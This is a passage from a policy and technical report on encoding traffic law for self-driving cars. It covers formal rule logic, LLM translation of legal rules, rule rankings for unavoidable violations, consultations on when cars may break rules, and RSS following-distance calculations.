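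The map can also be wrong. If it shows a median that the road doesn't have, the car will apply the exception for divided highways and keep going. A one-metre error in measuring the gap can reverse the verdict on a car that stopped half a metre or less before the limit, though it hardly matters if the car stopped five metres before it. A reviewer can use the robustness score to set aside every drive whose margin is smaller than the likely sensing error.

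### What researchers have formalised

Rizaldi and Althoff were among the first to formalise traffic law for self-driving cars. In 2015 they put parts of the Vienna Convention into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that mathematicians use for proofs. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes how Rizaldi and other colleagues later formalised three German overtaking rules. They verified the rules in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and monitored whether a self-driving car complied with a formalised rule.

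A proof of this sort is stronger evidence than any number of test drives, but it applies to a mathematical model of the car and depends on that model's assumptions. The Convention was also hard to formalise because, as Maierhofer and colleagues point out, it is less concrete than national law.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules in the literature. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, they formalized rules for roads with separate carriageways and tested them on public driving data. In 2025, Manas and colleagues still described encoding a whole traffic code as arduous and noted that researchers often start with a subset of the rules.

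The motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues are probably the best known of these subsets. The team published nine rules and tested eight on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most of them filmed by drones over German highways. Only 36.56 percent of the vehicles obeyed all eight. About 63 percent kept the required following distance, 78 percent kept to the speed limits, and nearly 95 percent avoided unnecessary braking.

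The percentages depend on about two dozen numbers that the team lists as "user-defined", so they don't establish that most German drivers break the law within a few seconds of being observed. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, because the recordings contained no stops, U-turns or jams. These perfect scores show that the formulas don't flag lawful driving, but not that they would detect a violation.

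The team's five intersection rules cover stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority by signs, and left turns. They assign each sign a number, and the car with the higher number has priority. A stop sign is 1, a give-way sign is 2, no sign is 3, and a priority road is 4 or 5, depending on the direction of travel.

At two real junctions, almost all drivers respected priority, but only about 90 percent of vehicles obeyed the stop-line rule. Most of the others rolled through slowly or stopped on or just beyond the line. The team used simulated traffic to test the traffic-light rule, which about 18 percent of vehicles broke, mostly by stopping slightly too late. This time the team also wrote test scenes by hand to cover situations missing from the recordings, including a car running a red light.

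These rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, signals from police officers and junctions with a blocked view. This is reasonable in a short research paper, but the omitted cases account for most of what makes a city junction difficult.

Manas and colleagues also describe a proposal for a machine-readable Digital Highway Code. Its developers use timed automata, which are diagrams of the states a car can be in, with clocks that control when it may move from one state to the next. This lets software search the diagram for any sequence of moves that breaks a rule, including sequences nobody has recorded.

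Computing speed no longer looks like the main obstacle to having a car check legal rules while driving. In *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2022) thought that legal reasoning would take too much computing for split-second decisions, and preferred to help engineers at the design stage. In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) have since checked a safety rule in well under a millisecond. In their example, a car reaches the end of a lane and can continue into either of two others. The program forecasts both choices, finds that the right-hand lane would bring the car within two seconds of hitting a slower vehicle, and approves the left-hand one. However, this is one rule, not a whole traffic code, and each result holds only if the other vehicles move as forecast.

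### Translating law with language models

Since formalising rules by hand is slow, researchers have tried using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *TR2MTL* used them to translate German and Vienna Convention rules into metric temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the translations were 72.91 percent accurate when GPT-4 was prompted to reason in steps.

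Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used a different target language, Prolog, in which a programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer derives what follows. They took twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line and tested three ways of having the model GPT-4.1 translate them. Given the rules in ordinary English with nineteen worked examples, the model translated 12 of the 20 correctly. Restating the rules in simplified, logic-like English produced 11 correct translations. The best method produced 15, without worked examples, by having the model identify who must do what, then describe the road scene, and only then write the logic.

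The error rates were 40, 45 and 25 percent. With only twenty rules, the gap between the best method and ordinary English is three translations, and it could easily change with another set of rules.

The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The model given ordinary English wrote "and" instead of "or" in one rule about lanes marked for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. Prolog has no built-in words for time, so "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition with no end. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested several models on requirements from outside traffic law and found that they often reversed the "if … then" in one requirement.

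A backwards rule is dangerous because it looks right. For example, reversing "if the red lights are flashing, the car is stopped" gives "if the car is stopped, the red lights are flashing". A car that drives straight past a bus with flashing red lights obeys the reversed rule because it never stops, while a car waiting at an ordinary traffic light breaks it. A tired reviewer could miss the reversal, but testing the rule on a recording of a car driving past a flashing bus would reveal it immediately. The fifth step of the procedure should therefore always include drives that break the intended rule.

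GPT-4.1 was no longer a leading model by 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even at 25 percent, a model saves time if it writes the first draft and a person checks every line. Better models won't remove all the need for people, because some of the law is imprecise. Zin and colleagues found that when a rule called for a safe distance, the model often produced an undefined condition named "safe distance", which is faithful to the rule but which a car can't use.

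### "Reasonable", "due care" and "without hindering"

Traffic codes are full of vague terms. Drivers must take due care, keep a reasonable distance, and turn without hindering others. Maierhofer and colleagues attribute this vagueness to courts' need to decide cases with little evidence. They argue that the rules for a self-driving car can be exact because the car records the whole scene.

McLachlan and colleagues stress that vague terms also let the law respond to events nobody foresaw and to situations where values compete. They contrast the rules for makers, such as detailed requirements for brakes, with the rules for drivers, such as "due care and attention". The rules for makers are easy to formalise, but a car can satisfy every one of them and still drive unlawfully. They call this the "semantic normative gap". Good recordings would help a court establish what happened, but they don't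 show an engineer what due care will require in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

The commonest remedy is to replace the vague term with a number. Maierhofer and colleagues chose these:

| Term | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Stop at a stop sign | Below 0.1 m/s for 3 seconds, within 1 metre of the line |
| Not endanger another car at a junction | Clear the shared area at least 1 second before the other car arrives, or enter at least half a second after it leaves, and don't make it brake |
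| Brake abruptly (no vehicle ahead) | Harder than 2 m/s² |
| Impede the traffic flow | At least 54 km/h slower than the car could properly go |

Stating a rule in numbers lets a machine check it and lets people argue about it. Under the last of these rules, a car doing 80 km/h on an empty motorway with no speed limit impedes nobody, though many drivers who came up behind it would disagree. Numbers also create sharp cutoffs. If the rule requires a three-second wait at a stop sign, a car that waits 2.9 seconds breaks it, but a car can wait three seconds, pull out without checking for traffic and still comply.

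If the number were set from recorded driving, at whatever most people do, it would reflect how people drive rather than what the law permits. Rolling through a stop sign isn't legal just because a tenth of drivers do it.

Court decisions are a better guide where they exist. The twenty German rules on the solid white line are quite specific. For example, a driver may not cross the line to pass a car that is waiting to turn left, or to chase and identify an offender whose offence did no harm. Courts reach such answers by weighing real facts, and they have the authority to give them. But they rule only on the disputes brought before them, and nearly all of those so far have involved human drivers. One of the twenty rules allows crossing "only in exceptional cases", but none mentions a parked delivery van, so the taxi from the start of this report would still be waiting behind one. Deciding whether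 a blocked lane should count as exceptional requires an order of priority among the rules as well as a definition.

Human review can handle the cases that neither numbers nor court decisions cover. The car records the drive, the program picks out anything close to a threshold, and a person with legal training decides whether the driving was reasonable. The decision comes too late to change the manoeuvre, but if reviewers record their reasons, engineers can turn a run of similar decisions into a new exception or a better threshold.

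The last remedy is for the state itself to publish the rules in machine-readable form. According to Manas and colleagues, the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021. An official version would spare each maker from writing its own, and would keep two companies' cars from following different meanings of "hinder" at the same junction. It would also let officials who answer to the public choose the numbers. But an official formula can be wrong, and every car would then have the same errors. Officials may also hesitate to publish a number for "due care" that a judge could reject a year later.

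Different terms need different remedies. Official numbers make the most sense for things cars do thousands of times a day, such as stopping at a line. "Due care" is probably better left out of the formulas. People should judge it from the recordings, because no finite list of conditions will capture it.

### Local variation and upkeep

The rule for passing a stopped school bus varies by state. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, a driver must wait until the signal goes off, the bus moves, or the bus driver signals the waiting driver to proceed. California's section mentions only the lights and the arm. A car programmed with California's rule would stay stopped in Texas even if the bus driver waved it on, which is inconvenient but lawful. If a car programmed with the Texas rule got the same wave in California, it would break the law by driving past flashing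 red lights. The Texas rule also requires software that can tell whether a bus driver is waving to the car or to a child.

States also differ on when oncoming drivers are exempt from stopping for a school bus. According to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Drivers Urged to be Extra Cautious, Alert as New School Year Begins*, a left-turn lane down the middle doesn't separate the two sides of a road, so oncoming drivers must stop. In California, a multiple-lane highway qualifies for the exemption even without a physical divider. On a street with two lanes each way and a turning lane between them, an oncoming car would have to stop in Texas but probably not in California.

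Engineers can handle much of this variation by separating a rule's structure from its local details. "Stay short of the bus until the duty ends" works in both states, and a table for each state would list what ends the duty and which roads are exempt. Maierhofer and colleagues designed their definitions to be reused in this way and expect that other countries could adapt them easily. The car must then select the right table, so the description of its operating domain should include the list of legal territories.

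Somebody also has to keep the tables up to date. California last amended its school-bus section in 1999. Amendments have a publication date, but a court can change what a rule means without changing its wording, and nobody notifies the carmaker. Maierhofer and colleagues promised in 2020 to keep their motorway rules updated online, and invited lawyers and developers everywhere to contribute. But a university group has no legal duty to keep such a promise and no power to make anyone install the updated rules.

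The maker is better placed because it already has to send software to its cars, and it should answer for any formal rule it installs. Each rule needs a record of the legal provisions and court decisions behind it, the date of the last legal check, the name of the lawyer who did the check, and the test drives the rule must accept and those it must reject. When a legislature or court changes one of those provisions or decisions, the maker can find every affected rule, correct it and rerun the tests.

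## Deciding when a car may break a traffic rule

A self-driving car will sometimes be unable to obey all of its rules, even if every formula is correct and up to date. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a self-driving taxi waiting at a red light, with parked cars on one side and a traffic island on the other. The taxi isn't allowed to cross the stop line or hold up the ambulance. It has to break one of the two rules, and traffic codes often don't specify which.

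Rules written for two parties can also conflict when a third is involved. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) give an example from the sea in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. A ship must hold its course and speed for a vessel that is overtaking it, and must turn to starboard for certain vessels crossing its path. If both vessels approach at once, the ship can't follow both rules. The maritime rules put avoiding a collision above strict compliance, but they don't specify which of the other rules a ship should break.

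The taxi behind the delivery van has a different problem, because it can obey every rule by staying where it is. But waiting delays its passenger and everyone queuing behind it until the courier returns, which could take a long time.

Sometimes a car would break the engineer's version of a traffic rule without breaking the law. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the officer's signal normally overrides the light, so a car that goes through breaks the formal rule only if the engineer forgot to include that exception. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, uses this case to argue that makers should have to list the conditions in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary street conditions or other people's safety, and then demonstrate what the car does in each. The list alone would be useful, since officials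 could compare makers' lists and ask about the gaps.

A company could instruct its cars never to break a traffic rule. That policy is easy to state and defend in court, but by adopting it the company still decides who is harmed or inconvenienced when the rules don't suit the conditions on the road.

### What Britain's law commissions asked

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend changes to the law, asked the public whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or "edge through" pedestrians. Edging through means driving towards people in the road so that anyone who doesn't move risks being touched and possibly injured. Human drivers sometimes do each of these things, and common sense and prosecutors' discretion usually settle whether it matters.

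The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart then published an analysis of the answers, which came from carmakers, insurers, lawyers, charities, police and private individuals.

| May the car … | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 said yes |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 said yes |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 said yes |
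| exceed the speed limit by the margin police tolerate? | 123 | About 60 said never, and about as many said sometimes |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | About 60 were strongly against, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions |

These people and organisations chose to write in, so the totals are a poor measure of public opinion. Their reasons are more useful.

Votes for letting a car drive onto the pavement were similar whether the purpose was to make way for an emergency vehicle or to avoid a collision, but the case for emergency vehicles is stronger. A car making way for an ambulance can do so at walking pace, after checking that the pavement is empty. The Confederation of Passenger Transport suggested a cap of about 5 km/h. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* reports that on 1 March 2026 an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, Texas,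 had to take another route because a driverless Waymo car was blocking the street.

Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, wrote that on streets with a 30 mph limit, swerving onto the pavement would very rarely be the best way to avoid a collision. It added that the car's sensors may not cover the pavement well enough, and that people can step out of buildings and gardens. Hitting the kerb at speed may also make the car hard to control. With a ban on swerving onto the pavement, people there would know that no self-driving car will steer at them, and the ban would do very little harm if Catapult is right that swerving seldom helps.

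The commissions' consultation paper also set out an argument for the ban based on fault. If a person runs into the road, the car should only brake, because it shouldn't endanger innocent bystanders to spare somebody who made a mistake. But under a United Nations resolution, automated driving systems should try to tolerate other people's errors safely, and a child who runs after a ball has made that kind of error. Catapult's argument is better because it depends on what swerving does to people and doesn't require anyone to decide who deserves protection.

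London's Metropolitan Police wanted cars to obey every relevant law and leave any decision to break one to the person in the driving seat. That works for a car with somebody ready to take over, but not for a robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat.

Many respondents found the question about pedestrians shocking. Charles Fox, who studies how cars and pedestrians negotiate for space, defended it most strongly. He argued from game theory that if people know a car will always stop, they will take priority over it every time and it will never get anywhere. He concluded that the car must pose a small but credible threat of hitting people or penalizing them in some other way.

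A car blocked by pedestrians can creep forward at a speed from which it can always stop before touching anyone, and it can sound its horn. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, also distinguished between encouraging pedestrians to give way and deliberately allowing contact. Some people will still stand in front of the car for fun and make it late, but that seems tolerable. The Freight Transport Association added a useful condition, that the car should edge forward only among people who are moving. A group standing still in the road may have gathered round somebody who is hurt, and software may not be able to tell.

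The commissions did not answer the three questions when they published the analysis. They concluded that nobody could write precise rules for every situation, and proposed a forum in which regulators and developers would work out how existing rules apply to self-driving cars, including when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement. One model for the forum was a working group in Singapore, where a technical standard published in 2019 ranks safety first and traffic flow second, and discusses crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car. The commissions' final report, which the Scottish Law Commission summarised in January 2022, kept the idea of a forum, and a UK government paper lists it as Recommendation 31. Unless the forum produces guidance that developers have to follow, each company will continue to answer the three questions privately.

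### Ranking the rules

Engineers need a way to specify which rule takes priority when two conflict. The best-known method is the rulebook, a finite set of rules with an order of priority. It comes from Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that used the method in its own cars.

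A rule here is a function that takes a possible outcome and returns a number measuring how badly that outcome violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number could be the seconds the car spends above 45, or those seconds multiplied by the largest excess speed. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If a rule had only two values, obeyed and broken, a car that had to break it would have no basis for choosing the smallest violation.

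The rulebook then compares outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does is outranked by some rule that *x* violates less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \forall r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y),\ \exists\, r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If the rulebook ranks all its rules in a single list, outcomes are compared in lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order. The top rule decides, and the second rule matters only when outcomes tie on the first. In minimum-violation planning, the car's software generates many possible paths, scores each against the rules, and takes the path that comes first in this order. No path counts as impossible, so the software always finds an answer, even if every path is bad and it has to take the least bad one.

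A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle and can stop, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance. Stopping is therefore the worst choice, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross. The car squeezes past if a developer then ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crosses if the developer ranks clearance higher.

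The team regards this freedom as an advantage because it lets developers settle details that don't affect whether a car meets the specification. But one such detail is how close the car passes to a parked van, which matters a great deal to a courier climbing out of it.

In another of their examples, a car can't stop in time and must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that somebody else caused, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. This may protect the company legally, but it is a terrible choice for everyone else if the object is a person who stepped out without looking and the oncoming vehicle is a slow truck. To prevent that, a rule about physical harm to people would have to rank above both collision rules, and a reader who saw only those two rules might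 not notice that it was missing.

### The blocked lane in numbers

The taxi behind the delivery van now has three options. The scores below are invented. Clearance shortfall is how much closer the taxi comes to a person or vehicle than it should.

| Option | Clearance shortfall (m) | Distance over the line (m) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Pass tightly | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pass slowly | 0 | 25 | 20 |

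If the ranking is clearance, line, delay, the taxi first rules out the tight pass, the only option with a clearance shortfall. It then compares distance over the line, which is 0 for waiting and 25 for passing slowly, so it waits. If delay ranks above line, the taxi still rules out the tight pass first, but it then passes slowly because that takes 20 seconds of delay and waiting takes 300.

Planners more commonly use a weighted sum. They multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and choose the option with the lowest total.

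| Option | Total with weights 100, 1, 1 | Total with weights 20, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 300 | 300 |
| Pass tightly | 50 + 20 + 5 = 75 | 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 |
| Pass slowly | 0 + 25 + 20 = 45 | 0 + 25 + 20 = 45 |

The taxi passes slowly when the weight on clearance is 100, but half a metre too close when it is 20. The switch happens at 40, a threshold that isn't written in the code and changes whenever the street does. An engineer who lowered the weight to fix an unrelated hesitation in car parks could therefore make the taxi pass couriers too closely without knowing it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the general faults of weights, which depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misread.

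A strict ranking has the opposite fault of never compromising. If the line rule ranks above delay, the taxi would wait three hours rather than put a wheel one centimetre over the paint, and if delay ranks higher, it would cross 25 metres of solid line to save one second. One remedy is to rank delay above the line but count only the seconds beyond the first 60. Waiting then scores 240 and the slow pass scores 0, so the taxi passes. If the taxi expects the van to leave within a minute, both options score 0 on delay, the line rule breaks the tie, and the taxi waits. People can understand this policy and object to the 60-second threshold if they think it is wrong.

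Computing time has been another obstacle to rankings, because the usual method solves a separate optimisation problem for each rule in turn. Halder and colleagues instead round the scores and pack them into one number, with the most important rule at the front. They use binary, but the idea also works in decimal. In this example, each rule gets three digits, and clearance is measured in tenths of a metre. If clearance ranks first, the line second and delay third, waiting scores 000 000 300, the slow pass 000 025 020, and the tight pass 005 020 005. The smallest number wins, so the taxi waits, as the ranking requires.

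This is a weighted sum with weights of a million, a thousand and one. It follows the ranking because no score can exceed 999, so a score never changes the digits that belong to the rule above it.

Halder and colleagues also use a broken-down vehicle as an example, and include a rule that the car must eventually return to its lane. The path that makes the most progress is not chosen because it stays on the wrong side of the road. The taxi's three scores include no such rule, so a planner using them could take the taxi past the van and leave it facing oncoming traffic for as long as the delay score improved.

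Swapping two entries in a self-driving taxi's list of priorities can be enough to make it cross a solid line when its lane is blocked. The swap is in effect a legal decision that a blocked lane excuses crossing the line, though it would look like tuning in a code review. The engineer who makes it usually has no authority to make law. Censi and colleagues recognised this and thought that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities.

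Lercher and colleagues propose a practical division of work in which regulators rank only the concerns they feel able to rank, and makers may add to that ranking but not reverse it. For the taxi, a regulator might rank clearance above both the line and delay, and leave those two unranked against each other. The tight pass then ranks below both other options, and nothing the maker adds can make it permissible. The maker still chooses between waiting and passing slowly. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can only remove permitted choices, whereas changing a single weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to audit.

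In tests of the approach on seven encounters between two, three or four ships, every rule breach was shown to be either forced by the ranking or unavoidable. This is promising for cars, but a car at a busy junction has to deal with many more road users in far less time, so we don't yet know how well the method works on a street.

### Who permits the breach

Tesla once decided for itself when its cars could break a traffic rule. A test version of its driver-assistance software let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when the surrounding roads had low speed limits and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Owners switched the feature on by choosing a driving profile. Early in 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update.

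The conditions suggest that somebody at Tesla had considered safety. But a full stop gives a driver, or software, time to notice a person missed at first glance. An exception that applies when the car detects nobody is least safe when the car has missed somebody. Tesla also had no power to grant the exception, and the person in the driving seat, still the legal driver, would have been responsible for breaking the rule.

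In Germany, a person called the technical supervisor makes this decision. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, a self-driving car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes possible manoeuvres and sends data about the scene to the supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor approves it. The taxi behind the van would stop, propose the slow pass, send its camera images and wait for the supervisor's decision.

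This makes a person responsible for each breach and creates a record of the decision. It also has the weaknesses that the San Francisco blackout and Waymo's school-bus case exposed in remote assistance. According to Centrum.cz, the Waymo car had first stopped for the bus, in Austin on 12 January 2026, so it broke the law only because remote staff gave it the wrong answer. A duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres would have helped only if the software had treated passing a loading school bus as dangerous in itself.

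A better safeguard would be a short list of manoeuvres that no one may authorise remotely, starting with passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Streetsblog USA similarly calls for defining remote helpers' powers, logging what they authorise, and being able to withdraw their authority quickly.

The legislature can also write the exception into the rule, as Britain has done for blocked lanes. Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. A self-driving taxi in Leeds could therefore pass a stopped van without breaking any rule, and its engineers wouldn't have to decide whether it should break one. A written exception is also public and applies equally to human drivers.

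Exceptions to traffic rules are hard to list because there are so many. Twenty rules make 190 pairs that might conflict, and Halder and colleagues think writing out every combination in advance is often unworkable. Written exceptions can also be inconsistent. The Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses driving on a pavement to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency, but an 1835 act that still applies in England and Wales creates a similar offence with no such excuse. Some statutes avoid listing exceptions by excusing anyone with "reasonable cause", but the law firm Burges Salmon told the commissions that this phrase hides some very complicated decisions.

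Legislatures should write exceptions for everyday situations, such as blocked lanes, officers' signals and ambulances. Asking a person for permission works for rare cases in which the car can safely stand still while it waits. In emergencies that leave no time to ask, the car needs a ranking of the rules that its maker has already shown to the regulator.

### Copying what human drivers get away with

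Many traffic violations by human drivers are routine, and the police mostly ignore them. British police guidance suggests a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10 percent plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph in a 70 mph zone. The commissions asked whether self-driving cars should be allowed the same margin.

Drivers appear to support the idea. In January 2019 the RAC, a British motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists. It found that 85 percent would let a self-driving car exceed the speed limit, within the margin, for safety, 75 percent to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and 68 percent to keep traffic flowing. The poll did not survey pedestrians.

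The safety argument justifies very little speeding. Amey, an infrastructure company, imagined a car overtaking a lorry when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the outer lane, forcing the car to speed up to get clear. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), which opposed any tolerance except for brief variations such as those caused by gradients, replied that a self-driving car should avoid getting into such a position. Even if it can't always do so, a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above obeying the speed limit already lets the car speed for the few seconds it needs to, without letting it cruise at 35.

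Avoiding sharp braking is an even weaker reason to exceed a lower limit. A car with an up-to-date map has the new limit long before it reaches the sign, so it can slow down gently. Temporary limits are harder to handle, but the remedy is to send them to the cars.

The argument about traffic flow is more serious. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, told the commissions that differences in speed between vehicles can be a significant factor in collisions. A car doing exactly 30 among drivers doing 35 may provoke risky overtaking. Zurich Insurance offered evidence from the A9, a trunk road in Scotland, where safety improved after the authorities raised the speed limit for lorries from 40 mph to 50. Those lorries were driving within the new limit, so if slow self-driving cars turn out to cause crashes, the A9 is a precedent for changing the law rather than for tolerating speeding.

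PACTS also argued that the margin reflects the limited accuracy of speed-measuring equipment and a police policy of concentrating on serious offenders, so it was never permission to drive faster. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin traced it to old speedometers and moments of inattention, neither of which applies to a self-driving car. Whether a person or software is driving, a car at 35 mph carries 36 percent more kinetic energy than the same car at 30. Transport Systems Catapult expected makers to compete for customers until the tolerated speed became normal. A fleet with the margin in its software would use it on every street, all day, whereas a human driver drifts over the limit only now and then. A company would also struggle to defend a crash at a speed it had deliberately programmed above the limit.

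So self-driving cars should keep to the speed limit except in an emergency. But some other tolerated violations may be worth copying, because human drivers commit them for other people's benefit. They cross a solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more room, or pull into a bus lane to let an ambulance through. Rolling through a stop sign or driving at 35 in a 30 zone, by contrast, saves the car's passengers a little time and puts the added risk mostly on people outside it. A manufacturer that wants its cars to copy a violation should have to show the regulator who benefits and who bears the risk. British law already lets drivers cross a solid line to overtake a bicycle travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear (Highway Code, Rule 129).

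## Setting how much risk the car may take with other people

A self-driving taxi that lawfully passes a stopped van must decide how much room to leave. Leaving more room reduces the risk to a courier who steps out of the van but increases the risk to an oncoming motorcyclist. Traffic law usually permits passing either close or wide, and it leaves similar discretion over how closely to follow the car in front and when to turn across traffic. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, points out that even routine choices about braking and distance determine which road users face more risk.

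No safety margin removes the risk of a collision completely. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. So somebody has to decide how large a margin is enough.

### A following distance, term by term

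Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a company that makes driving software, developed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, and it starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers shouldn't hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way. They should also be careful where the view is limited, and must avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

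The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and it may be speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, perhaps less hard than the front car. The gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances.

The calculation needs six quantities:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
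- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- $b_r$ is the braking the rear car can be sure of achieving;
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking it assumes of the front car.

During the response time, the rear car covers $v_r\rho$ metres at its starting speed, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ because it is accelerating. Its speed is then $v_r + a\rho$. Stopping from any speed takes the square of that speed divided by twice the braking rate, which gives the rear car's braking distance and also the front car's. The minimum gap is therefore

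$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the front car may brake at 8. The table shows the gap for two values of the rear car's assured braking.

| Part of the gap (m) | Assured braking 4 m/s² | Assured braking 6 m/s² |
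|---|---|---|
| Response time at starting speed | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Braking from 21 m/s | 55.13 | 36.75 |
| Minus the front car's stopping distance | −25.00 | −25.00 |
| Minimum gap | 40.38 | 22.00 |

When a car's gap to the car in front is too short, it may not exceed the acceleration limit during the response time. It must then brake at its assured rate or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof works step by step through time. A crash can only come after an unsafe gap, and the required response always ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for cars driving one behind the other in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs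 about moving machines.

The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest result. This makes the check fast enough to run while driving, and an engineer can understand why the car braked by reading a single comparison.

### What one braking figure decides

The proof holds for both a 22-metre gap and a 40-metre gap. The choice depends on how hard the engineers are willing to assume the car can brake.

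The figure for assured braking greatly affects how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap at 20 metres per second, one lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour with assured braking of 4 metres per second squared, and about 2,670 with 6. Real traffic is messier, but driving style is known to affect capacity. In the simulations in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010), some vehicles had cruise control that adapted to traffic, for instance by closing gaps at bottlenecks. Each additional 1 percent of vehicles with this system raised capacity by about 0.3 percent.

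The figure also determines who bears the consequences if the engineers are wrong. Suppose they assume 6, but on a wet day the car manages only 4. If it is following at 22 metres when the car in front makes its emergency stop, it will hit that car at about 12 metres per second, or 27 mph. The people in the front car had no say in the assumption. If the engineers assume 4, the car leaves about the same gap as a driver following the two-second rule. The consequences are then mostly delay for the taxi's passenger and the traffic behind, plus some annoyance as other drivers keep pulling into the gap.

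How hard the car in front is assumed to brake also affects the gaps, though less. German regulation let designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, according to *Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022), a set of slides from the engineers' professional body. Assuming 10 instead of 8 adds 5 metres to both gaps. Designers who assumed no limit would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already stationary, which would increase the gaps to 65 and 47 metres.

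Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulation should set these values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. That seems right, and most urgent for the rear car's braking. A company that assumes 6 can offer quicker trips than one that assumes 4, while much of the extra danger falls on people who aren't its customers.

### A standard without numbers

IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, is the industry's attempt to make such assumptions explicit. It covers common situations, such as following another vehicle, passing a cyclist, meeting oncoming traffic, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists what a designer must assume about other road users, including their highest speed, hardest braking and longest response time. The assumptions should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically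 possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

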